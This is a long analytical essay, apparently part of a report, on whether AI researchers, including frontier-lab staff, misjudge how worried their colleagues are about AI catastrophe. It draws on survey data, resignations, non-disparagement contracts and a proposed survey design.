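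Other results make it harder to treat the numbers as settled beliefs. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the other participants'.

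Grace doubts that people who answered "5%" in her survey meant something as tiny as 0.0001%. Someone who meant that and felt they had to enter a whole number would put 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them had meant a minuscule number. Finally, if a little reflection lowered estimates that much, people who had thought hard about the subject should give lower ones, but their median was 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. This last argument is the weakest because, as the survey paper notes, people who are already worried are more likely to think about the subject.

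The survey's results were also inconsistent. The median estimate was 5% for the chance of AI causing extinction, but 10% for the chance of it doing so through loss of human control, which is only one of the ways it could happen. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random assignment should have made the groups alike. Describing a particular way for things to go wrong seems to have made disaster feel more likely. Respondents' dates were inconsistent too. They expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

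Grace's best reply about non-response is that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave a median of 5%, which shows that committed worriers didn't produce the result. But these answers also make the survey a worse measure of private worry, because a number that someone comes up with on the spot, about a question they can't remember considering, is not a fear they have been hiding from their colleagues.

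Even people who constantly discuss the odds of catastrophe may mean something different by them than an outsider would. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A researcher can hold such an estimate for years before feeling afraid. Axios reported that early in 2026, OpenAI employee Hieu Pham wrote, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing."

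Whether the field passes the first part of the test therefore depends on what counts as worry. If giving catastrophe at least a 10% chance is enough, around 40% of researchers are worried, and even heavy non-response bias would leave a sizeable minority. That is enough for the looser version of the test, though a strict definition of pluralistic ignorance requires a majority. If worry means that catastrophe is the danger a researcher fears most, the share is probably between 3% and 12%, judging by the UCL answers.

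The sceptics are right that most researchers are not privately terrified, but that doesn't mean their colleagues' calm has no effect on them. Seeing calm colleagues may be what kept researchers who put the risk at 10% from becoming afraid.

### Inside the frontier labs

The people building the most powerful systems may be more worried than the average author of an AI paper, but none of the larger surveys separates staff at frontier labs such as Anthropic from the rest of industry, which can include a bank's fraud-detection team. Grace and colleagues found the same 5% median for extinction in industry as in universities, though people in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average researcher. According to Responsible AI UK, about the same share of UCL respondents named existential risk in both groups. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely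 to think the public worries too much about AI.

Safety researchers, on the other hand, are clearly more worried than others in AI. Field asked people how far they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Field's sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A journalist who speaks mainly to a lab's safety team could easily overestimate how worried the lab's staff are as a whole.

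The available evidence about the labs themselves is mostly what insiders believe about their colleagues. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but feel locked in a race. Two people who lead safety-related teams at Anthropic backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance of this above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

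All of these are guesses about colleagues, except Hubinger's figure for himself. Coxon was explaining why he had quit, and Hubinger and Marks work among people who focus on the danger. But Coxon's view of OpenAI matches leogao's guess that few of its staff take extinction seriously. Their agreement is some evidence, because leogao was arguing that this is normal for a large company, while Coxon was arguing that it is irresponsible. There is less agreement about Anthropic. Carlsmith thinks he is more worried than most of his colleagues there, so Hubinger's "we" may not include everyone.

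About 40% of the authors who answered Grace and colleagues' survey gave an estimate of at least 10%, so the 10% estimates Sun heard in her interviews are not unique to the labs.

If Marks is right about seniority, the most worried people in a lab are also the most widely heard. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Coxon as writing that executives choose their words in the press to sound sensible, "but I hear the same people express fear privately". This would be preference falsification aimed at outsiders. It could mislead researchers elsewhere who know the labs only through the news, but not colleagues like Coxon who had heard the fear for themselves.

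## Whether AI researchers misjudge their colleagues

The second part of the test is whether AI researchers underestimate how worried their colleagues are, and very few people have tried to measure this. The best direct evidence, from 2022, covers researchers who work on language technology. On average, they guessed almost exactly how many of their colleagues thought an AI catastrophe was plausible.

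### The NLP Community Metasurvey

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2023) reports a "metasurvey" of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, respondents gave their own opinions and predicted those of others in the field. The survey's designers took the idea from surveys of philosophers, whose organisers suspected that a field's received wisdom is based on what most people think most people think.

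Respondents read 32 opinionated statements and agreed or disagreed with each, fully or weakly. They had no neutral option, but they could answer that they were badly informed or that the question made no sense. After each group of statements, they chose one of five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on) to predict what share of active NLP researchers would agree with each statement. Michael and colleagues used the midpoint of each band to calculate the average guess.

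An active researcher was anyone who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, and 6,323 people met that definition. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 were active researchers, about 5% of the 6,323. The published results cover only those 327.

| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% | +1 |
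| Understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% | −2 |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% | −16 |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% | +30 |

If pluralistic ignorance were the explanation, the average guess about catastrophe should have been well below 36%. It was 37%, which is evidence against that explanation for that group at that time.

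The method could have detected such an error, since it detected many others. On 19 of the 32 statements, the average guess was wrong by at least ten points. In the largest error, respondents thought that nearly half of their colleagues believed bigger versions of existing systems would solve practically everything, when about a sixth did. Michael and colleagues suggest that the public discussion of ever-larger models did not reflect what most of the field thought.

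Respondents also overestimated their colleagues' pessimism. They guessed that 73% would call NLP's past impact on the world positive, but 89% did. Michael and colleagues suspect that pessimists were overrepresented in public debate, which would be hard to reconcile with everybody in the field hiding their doubts.

Respondents also greatly underestimated how many of their colleagues wanted the field to draw more on subjects such as linguistics and cognitive science. The average guess was 53%, but 82% wanted this. Michael and colleagues suggested that researchers weren't already doing more of this work because few people knew how to get useful results from it. A field can therefore badly misjudge its own opinions and still have some other reason for carrying on as before, which calls for caution about the third part of the test.

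### How far to trust the 37%

Guesses about percentages tend to drift towards 50%, which could hide a real underestimate. Suppose a third of the respondents had no idea how many colleagues found a catastrophe plausible, and their guesses averaged 50%. For the overall average to be 37%, the other two thirds must have averaged

(37 − 50/3) ÷ (2/3) ≈ 30.5%.

Fitting a straight line to all 32 pairs of figures shows how strong this drift was. The average guess rose by only about 0.44 points for each extra point of actual agreement. The line predicts a guess of about 41% for a statement with 36% agreement. The guess about catastrophe was four points lower, but guesses typically miss the line by about seven points, so this is at most weak evidence that respondents underestimated their colleagues' concern.

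The same line predicts a guess of 57% for revolutionary social change, which is what respondents gave. Ordinary drift is therefore enough to explain their 16-point error on that statement. Their error about scaling needs a further explanation, because the line predicts a guess of 33% and they gave 47%.

An accurate average can also hide many individual mistakes. The average would be 37% if 65% of respondents chose the 20–40% band and the rest chose 40–60%, and nearly everyone would then be roughly right. It would also be 37% if 45% chose the lowest band, 30% chose 40–60% and 25% chose 60–80%. In that case, nobody would have picked the correct band, and almost half of respondents would have thought the view was rare.

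Individual guesses were poor. In a 2022 version of the paper, Michael and colleagues grouped respondents by how confident they were in their predictions. Across all the statements, the "completely confident" did worst, missing by 20.9 points on average, and the "slightly confident" did best, missing by 18.5. Pluralistic ignorance requires a shared mistake, so errors in both directions don't qualify. They could still matter, because a worried researcher who greatly underestimates how many colleagues share the worry may keep quiet, even if another researcher greatly overestimates it.

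The respondents also chose to take part. They predicted the views of all 6,323 active researchers, but Michael and colleagues could check the predictions only against the answers of the 327 who responded. If people who found a catastrophe plausible were more likely to respond, the true share was below 36% and the average guess was too high. If they were less likely to respond, the guess was too low. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the membership of the field's professional society, and about three quarters of respondents followed the field on Twitter. The mix matters because some groups were more likely than respondents overall to find a catastrophe plausible. The share was 46% among women and 53% among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority.

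Only 72 of the respondents (22%) worked in industry, and the published results don't separate frontier labs from other companies. The survey also closed about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it predates much of the field's debate about AI risk.

Finding a catastrophe plausible is also a much weaker attitude than worrying about one. In *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post by one of the organisers, a reader objected that "plausible" might mean at least a 1% chance to some people and "not completely impossible" to others. The organiser agreed, and explained that people who tested early drafts had pushed for wording that seemed more open to debate. Respondents also pictured different events. Some thought the idea ridiculous because nobody would hand an AI the "big red button", while others imagined a minor warning system making a mistake during a tense standoff. Most of those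 who found such a catastrophe plausible, making up 23% of all respondents, also thought NLP research would do good overall.

Michael and colleagues argue that vague wording affects people's opinions and their predictions equally, so comparing the two is still meaningful. This is a fair defence of the result about plausibility, but respondents did not predict how many colleagues were frightened of a catastrophe, or how many would stop work if others did.

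### Whether the worried thought they were alone

Pluralistic ignorance is supposed to hold back the people who are worried, so their guesses about their colleagues' views matter more than the overall average. Michael and colleagues report how opinions correlate with one another and with demographics, but not whether people who thought a catastrophe plausible guessed differently from people who didn't.

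The two groups could have erred in opposite directions. If the 36% who agreed gave an average guess of *a*, and the 64% who disagreed gave an average guess of *b*, then

0.36*a* + 0.64*b* = 37.

Suppose the researchers who took catastrophe seriously guessed that only 25% of the field agreed with them. The others must then have guessed about 44% to produce the accurate average. The first group would have underestimated how many colleagues shared their view, as the hypothesis requires, but this would not show in the average. If the first group guessed 50% instead, the others must have guessed about 30%, and the first group would have overestimated how many colleagues agreed with them.

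The false consensus effect makes the second case more likely. In *Misperceptions About Others*, Bursztyn and Yang (2022) reviewed 79 papers on such errors and found that people's own attitudes strongly predict the attitudes they attribute to others. When the average estimate is right, this tendency means that people who hold a view overestimate how common it is. Anyone with the individual answers could quickly check this, but nobody seems to have published such an analysis.

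### Later evidence

No published survey appears to have repeated this test on AI researchers in general since 2022, and none appears to have run it inside a frontier lab. The other evidence is about different questions or different groups.

In an older survey, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how much they disagreed with "the typical AI researcher" about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. More than half answered "not much", although their forecasts varied widely. They seem to have underestimated how divided the field was, as the Princeton students did about drinking. But they gave no numerical guess that anyone could check, and someone can misjudge when colleagues expect such machines but still be right about how many of them fear AI. AI Impacts also remarked that it is hard to tell whether voiced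 opinions come from "a loud minority or the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg".

The closest thing to a repeat is a survey of people who work on AI safety. In April 2024 the technology company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, including some at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and recruited them mostly by posting on two online forums. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that respondents rated statements beginning "I think" and later rated versions beginning "I think the community believes".

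They were good at predicting which lines of research their colleagues found promising. On three subjects closer to alarm, they were wrong:

- They thought that their colleagues generally expected AGI within five years, but most did not actively expect it.
- They thought their colleagues saw safety research and making AI more capable as incompatible, but most disagreed with that.
- They were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they thought their colleagues were.

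All three errors overstated the group's alarm, whereas the pluralistic-ignorance explanation predicts that people in the wider field underestimate their colleagues' alarm. More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, but AE Studio does not report what percentage they expected to support it.

Alignment researchers are a special case, since concern is the norm among them and is part of the job.

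AE Studio found a similar error in a separate survey of about 250 active members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Respondents predicted that members would rate AI risk and other existential risks at 4.43 out of 5 as a cause to work on, but the actual average was 3.84. The movement's spending matched the predictions better than the actual ratings. AE Studio suggests that people mistook the priorities of large funders for everyone's.

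These results fit the older finding from Vassar that people judge a large group by its most visible members. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on interviews with 17 safety experts, found more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer had expected. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the team behind another survey of AI researchers, who thought the field's range of views was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". Some of the loudest voices on AI warn of extinction and others promise abundance, so a researcher who relied on them could overestimate or underestimate how worried their colleagues are.

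The only evidence from the frontier labs is guesses about colleagues' views by insiders such as leogao, Carlsmith, Hubinger and Marks. Nobody can tell whether those guesses are accurate without polling the colleagues.

### Groups that do misjudge themselves

Large errors are common in other groups. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans for *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half*. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, depending on the policy, but the average guess was 37% to 43%. Drift towards the middle can lower guesses about a popular policy towards 50%, but not below it. Americans were wrong about which side was the majority, a mistake NLP researchers didn't make about catastrophe.

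Americans also have a harder task, because they are guessing about hundreds of millions of strangers whom they know largely through the news, while NLP researchers meet at conferences and read one another's papers. But expertise does little to prevent misjudgments. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) used six surveys in the United States and China that included political and intellectual elites. The elites, like the public, underestimated how many people held pro-climate views, and their guesses leaned towards their own opinions.

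Scientists can misjudge one another too. For *Normative Dissonance in Science*, Anderson, Martinson and De Vries (2007) surveyed 3,247 early- and mid-career researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Most endorsed ideals such as sharing findings openly and judging work on its merits. They thought they mostly lived up to these ideals themselves, but that other scientists typically broke them more than they followed them. Some of this is probably self-flattery, and the survey had no independent record of anyone's behavior. Even so, a scientist with that view of colleagues would be slow to trust them to hold back from a dangerous experiment. In a race between labs, this distrust could do as much harm as misjudging how much colleagues fear the risks.

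Bursztyn and Yang found that when people misjudge others, most usually err in the same direction, and that the errors are much larger when they judge a group they don't belong to. An Anthropic engineer may therefore have a fair idea of what nearby colleagues think but a poor idea of what Google DeepMind's staff think. In the two-lab game, whether a lab pauses depends on beliefs about what the other lab's staff think.

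Published studies probably make misperception look more common than it is, because researchers look for it where they already suspect it. The metasurvey is useful partly because it covered 32 subjects at once. Its respondents misjudged one another on most of them, so we should be somewhat skeptical of an AI researcher's impression of the field on any subject. But their average guess was right on the subject most closely related to extinction.

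### A study that would settle it for the labs

Nobody has asked these questions of the people who build the most capable models, though it would not be difficult. An outside body could survey a random sample of technical staff from each frontier lab, pay them for their time, and keep their answers from their employers.

Each person would say how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction or something similar, how much that risk troubles them, and whether they would want their lab to pause if its rivals did. They would also guess how their colleagues answered, through precise questions such as "What percentage of technical staff at your company gave extinction at least a 10% chance?" The organisers would pay extra for accurate guesses. Half the sample would guess before giving their own views, in case the order matters.

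Survey respondents should make separate guesses about their own team, their company and rival labs. *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public*, an Irish study, is a good model. Its 467 farmers and 1,200 other people rated how worried they were about climate change, and how worried they thought farmers and the general public were. It found that the errors differed between the two groups.

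To allow for drift, the survey needs a control question about something nobody would hide. Suppose 40% of a lab's staff learned to program before they were twelve, and their colleagues guess 45%. If 40% are also worried about extinction but their colleagues guess 25%, that guess is 20 points below the 45% expected from drift.

Staff might not trust a promise of anonymity. The organisers could check by asking half the sample directly whether they are worried, and giving the other half a coin to flip in private. Anyone who gets heads answers "yes" regardless, and anyone who gets tails answers truthfully. No single "yes" then reveals anything. But if a share *y* of this half answers "yes", the share who are worried is

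2*y* − 1,

so 70% answering "yes" would mean that 40% are worried. The coin nearly doubles the margin of error in this example. If the direct question gives a much lower figure, people are hiding their worry even from the survey.

The response rate matters more than the number of people. If 80% of the sample answers and 40% of those are worried, then between 32% (0.8 × 0.4) and 52% of the whole sample is worried, depending on what the other 20% think. An average guess of 15% would therefore be too low. At the metasurvey's response rate of about 5%, the same calculation for its 36% gives a range from 2% to 97%.

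The organisers should decide in advance what would count as pluralistic ignorance. A reasonable rule would be that worried staff guess at least ten percentage points below the true share at their own lab, after allowing for drift. If their guesses are within a few points, the explanation fails for that lab. Staff may also be right about their own lab but guess far too low for its rivals. Correcting that error might help labs agree to pause together, but the error would not explain why colleagues stay quiet around one another.

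Everyone would have to record their guesses before seeing any results. Grace (2016) tried this informally when she invited blog readers to predict the median answers to an AI Impacts survey. The organisers could then test the third part of the definition by giving the results to randomly chosen teams some months before the others and comparing how many people in each group raise concerns or ask to change projects. Teams in the same building would quickly share the results, so randomising by office might be better.

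Such a study would come too late to show what lab staff believed before July 2026. Senior executives were among the signers of that month's statement on slowing AI, Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Staff who guess their colleagues' views accurately now may simply have read the list of names.

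## What keeps AI researchers quiet and what their silence does to the field

AI researchers can have reasons to keep quiet even when they know how worried their colleagues are, and those reasons have changed. Around 2010, a computer scientist who talked about dangerous superintelligence risked looking like a crank. By 2024 the subject was fairly respectable, but people leaving OpenAI could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company.

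### From fringe subject to hot topic

For decades, it was slightly embarrassing to expect human-level AI, because researchers had promised it in the 1950s and 1960s and lost funding when it didn't arrive. Fearing it was more embarrassing, since anyone who feared it also had to expect it. In 2009, a panel convened by the main American AI society to consider long-term dangers reported that its members doubted there would be an "intelligence explosion". The panel suggested explaining to the public why scientists were comfortable.

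In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence and an open letter in January 2015 made the subject safer to discuss. Thousands of people signed the letter, including leading academics and the founders of DeepMind. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and referred to the dangers only as "potential pitfalls", so researchers could signal some concern by signing it without looking frightened. Others were unmoved. That year Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil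 AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

The stigma around AI risk gave worried researchers a reason to keep quiet, but it doesn't show how many of them there were. People who scorned the subject may not have been secretly worried, since some academics had looked at the arguments and thought them bad. Krueger has written that claims on the forum where many safety researchers publish lead some established academics to conclude that the writers are confident because they know so little.

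After the release of ChatGPT, the organisers of the 2023 statement on extinction risk still thought it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about AI's most severe risks. Their preamble, quoted in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, adds that the statement is meant to create common knowledge.

Safety research has since become fashionable. Saphra calls it a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with mentors, rose about 20-fold in three years. People also speak more bluntly while still working at a lab. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI comparing a coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Axios also reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that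 racing forward at all costs seems absurd to anyone who understands what is at stake.

A researcher who would once have sounded like a crank for voicing fears about AI may now sound like a salesperson. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or making its products sound impressive by calling them dangerous. In June 2026 the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public.

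### Contracts and press offices

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all the shares they had already earned.

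The secrecy may have misled people more than the ban did. Outsiders will read nothing into former employees' silence if they know that those employees can't criticise the company, but otherwise they will think that dozens of well-informed people have left OpenAI without finding much to complain about.

OpenAI retreated within a week. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* records that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the provision should never have existed and that he hadn't known about it. Leaked documents then cast doubt on his claim not to have known, because they showed that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement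 Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May the company promised former staff that it would not cancel their shares. It also released most of them from the ban on criticising the company, except those it had promised not to criticise in return. Nobody knows how many people had kept quiet because of the threat.

Twelve days later, 13 current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The risks they listed ran from deeper inequality to human extinction. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and much of what worried the signers was legal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

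- Companies should not ban criticism about risks or punish it by withholding money.
- They should give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body.
- They should let staff raise such concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- They should not retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

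Five of the signers still worked at a lab. Four of them, all at OpenAI, withheld their names, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed with his. Only two of the eight who had left were anonymous. The numbers are tiny and the signers chose themselves, but this is the pattern that fear of retaliation would produce. Anonymity also makes a signature less useful to colleagues, because someone at OpenAI who read the letter could learn that at least four people there were worried enough to sign, but not whom to talk to.

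Most of the pressure is milder than the threat of losing shares. Transformer reports that from about 2022, as the labs turned research into products, they restricted what staff could publish and post online. A former OpenAI employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for unflattering implications. In a 2025 online discussion, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind guessed that large companies let staff talk to journalists or appear on podcasts partly because they trust those staff not to say anything that would make an alarming headline. Someone who broke that trust would probably lose permission to do interviews, and would risk their job only if they kept giving interviews without it.

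Researchers can also fear speaking out more than any actual threat warrants. A former OpenAI researcher recalled in the same discussion a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, though in hindsight there was often nothing specific to be afraid of. Even during a period when they hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI, the researcher was scared of making people angry enough to fire them. An Anthropic employee regularly told colleagues that the world's approach to AI was reckless and faced few social consequences, but didn't expect the same at other labs.

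### What people said when they left

Resignations may be useful evidence, because people can say after leaving what they felt unable to say before. But three well-known cases are quite different from one another.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023. He said he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without considering how this would affect the company, which he thought had acted very responsibly. His fear was recent, because he had previously believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He also said that, at 75, it was time to retire. His case shows that concern for an employer can restrain even a very eminent researcher whom nobody has threatened.

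Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time before reaching a breaking point. He said that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". When OpenAI announced his team in 2023, it said that superintelligence might cause human extinction, so Leike could say that AI might be catastrophic without resigning. But until he resigned, he hadn't said publicly that OpenAI was handling the danger badly.

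Leike also urged OpenAI's remaining staff to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with appropriate gravity. People who were secretly terrified would probably not need that advice, so he seems to have thought that many of them really were calm. That was also leogao's impression and, two years later, Jacob Coxon's.

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until 9 February 2026, when he published a resignation letter. His warning that "the world is in peril" made headlines, but the rest of the sentence, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, attributes the peril to a series of connected crises and not only to AI or bioweapons. Sharma drew heavily on poets such as Rilke and argued that people's wisdom must grow as fast as their power over the world, according to Business Today (2026). He said he might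 study poetry and devote himself to "courageous speech". This suggests he had felt constrained at Anthropic, but it isn't clear what he had wanted to say there.

None of the three said they had misjudged how worried their colleagues were, so their departures are evidence of pressure to keep quiet, not of pluralistic ignorance. They are also weak evidence about the people who stayed. A few anguished resignations from a company of thousands could happen whether half the remaining staff were frightened or hardly any were. People who resign publicly are unusual, since they have decided that they can do without the job and that the public should know why they left. Many of those who stay may be unworried, or may have the reasons for staying that Carlsmith and others give.

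### Should lab researchers oppose the race in public?

In 2025 two writers on an online forum tried to change what the AI safety community expects of people who work at labs. They argued that researchers who privately thought the race to superintelligence was unacceptably dangerous, and that an international ban would be better, should say so publicly. These researchers could keep their jobs, and even keep trying to help their own lab win, as long as they made clear that they would rather everyone stopped. The writers also argued that staff with influence should press their lab to let employees say this without punishment.

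Their main argument was about common knowledge. Governments are unlikely to negotiate a halt if they think the experts don't want one, and experts who stay silent make it look as though they don't. They compared this to nuclear arms control, in which the United States kept building weapons while openly signalling that it would prefer both sides to have fewer. They also feared that someone who joins a lab to improve it may slowly settle for being one of the good people there, and that nobody can hold them to their real view if they have never stated it in public.

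The writers then asked outsiders to enforce the norm by praising people who joined labs and spoke out, and being deeply sceptical of the motives of those who joined and said nothing.

One of the writers described having much the same conversation with several friends at labs. The friend says they would lose respect at work if they called for a halt. The writer replies that asking for a rule that binds every company is more loyal than asking for safety measures that only the friend's employer would have to pay for. The friend accepts the logic but says that colleagues would still react badly and might even get them fired. This would be pluralistic ignorance if the friends are wrong about their colleagues, but they may be right.

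Several lab employees answered the call in the discussion. One at OpenAI wrote that it seemed really bad to race to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to stop it killing everyone, and wished the labs could coordinate not to. The Anthropic employee who spoke freely at work was about 70% confident that a decades-long global moratorium would be a substantial improvement. This employee, who worked on making models more capable, said they would probably quit if they thought large fractions of people at other labs felt similarly and would reciprocate.

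This person's situation is close to that of a lab in the two-lab assurance game. They say outright that their decision to keep working depends on what people at rival labs think. But a poll alone might not have changed that decision, because they also doubted that enough of those people would act on their feelings in the same way.

Other lab staff disagreed with the proposal itself and were not hiding alarm. One OpenAI researcher opposed a ban or pause but thought colleagues should feel free to call for one. Another thought dangerous superintelligence was probably humanity's greatest threat but very unlikely to kill or disempower everyone in the next few decades, and that speeding up OpenAI's work was good. The safety researcher at Google DeepMind, who made the fullest case against the proposal, asked readers to consider disagreement as a possible explanation before concluding that silent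 staff had been corrupted.

The DeepMind researcher thought a ban was politically hopeless, so publicly calling for one would achieve little. If people noticed the statement, senior managers might come to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers and stop listening to them about decisions they could actually influence. The researcher thought an internal memo would reach colleagues with less risk. They also said they would be shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of lab employees would publicly ask for all labs, including their own, to be shut down.

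Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, replied that a dozen respected people inside one lab could be enough to make it acceptable to discuss the view there. He also objected that when worried researchers give interviews, listeners hear cheerful talk about alignment and conclude that the scientists have things under control. The DeepMind researcher partly conceded this. They thought audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company isn't fully speaking their mind, but were sad that their own recent interview might lead viewers to the wrong conclusions.

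Another participant had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause and now thought it premature. They worried that calling for a halt too early might use up public patience that campaigners would need later, when the evidence of danger was stronger. A different critic warned that once the community expected such statements, people would feel pressure to make them whether or not they believed them. That would be preference falsification in favour of alarm. It would also make the statements worthless as evidence of what lab staff think, which was the main thing the proposal was supposed to provide.

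The July 2026 letter had 1,134 signers, more than twenty times the researcher's guess of 50. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes them as engineers and executives close to the frontier. But the letter asked for much less than shutting everyone down, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2025, so the number of signers doesn't show that the researcher had misjudged their colleagues then.

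### Does plain speech draw out private agreement?

Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had made a broader argument earlier in 2025, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks listeners will treat belief in the danger as shameful if the speaker does, and are more likely to take the danger seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious problem.

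Soares's best example is a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest warning anyone gave was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that self-improving AI would wipe humanity out, and thought this could start within three years. The guests had toned down their views for someone who was already at least as alarmed as they were.

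Soares also describes the response to his and Yudkowsky's bluntly titled book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. People with a slight personal connection to the authors, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well.

He acknowledges that famous strangers mostly didn't reply, and that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. The last group matters most for pluralistic ignorance among researchers, and their refusals could mean disagreement, caution or lack of interest. The endorsers had also already seen a book-length argument, so their endorsements can't show whether plain speech revealed existing agreement or created it. Only the dinner clearly shows existing agreement, and it is one anecdote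 about a politician.

Soares and a friend also drew opposite lessons from the governor's veto of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports. The friend, who had helped draft the bill, thought it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too timid. Opponents of AI regulation were talking about competition with China and protection for big companies, which suggested to him that they had never understood that such a bill was about extinction. He accepts that the veto fits both views. The friend later admitted that the book's endorsements were a surprise, but pointed out that bluntness working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

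Readers of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* mostly accepted that people should not sound ashamed of their views, but some thought the advice could backfire. One argued that treating a contested claim as obvious makes listeners feel that the speaker takes them for idiots. Another agreed with Soares about confidence but rejected his level of alarm. This reader suggested that people find a position they can state without embarrassment, such as that the risk is real and society should do more about it, and state it plainly.

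Soares calls a statement courageous when the speaker says what they really think the main problem is, which they can do politely. He considers it courageous for a lab employee to say that all AI companies should ideally shut down but that they are building the technology anyway because they expect to do it better than the next person. Someone who fears superintelligence but talks only about terrorists and bioweapons is, in his view, being timid.

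The response to a warning depends on more than its content. Fortune (2026) calls Leike's resignation post nearly identical to Coxon's, but Leike's drew 6.1 million views and Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Fortune attributes the difference more to the political climate than to the argument. A participant in the 2025 debate similarly said that attitudes in Washington shifted after ChatGPT let everyone see what AI could do. This is much stronger evidence that groups respond to visible progress than that they respond to a few brave people.

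### Effects on research

Researchers who think their peers dismiss a subject have a reason to work on something else. The incentive is strongest for students and recent graduates, who need older colleagues to hire and recommend them. The contempt that Krueger and Saphra describe is well documented, but the claim that it steers researchers away from safety work is mostly an inference. No survey appears to have asked young researchers whether they gave up safety work because of what they thought their colleagues would say.

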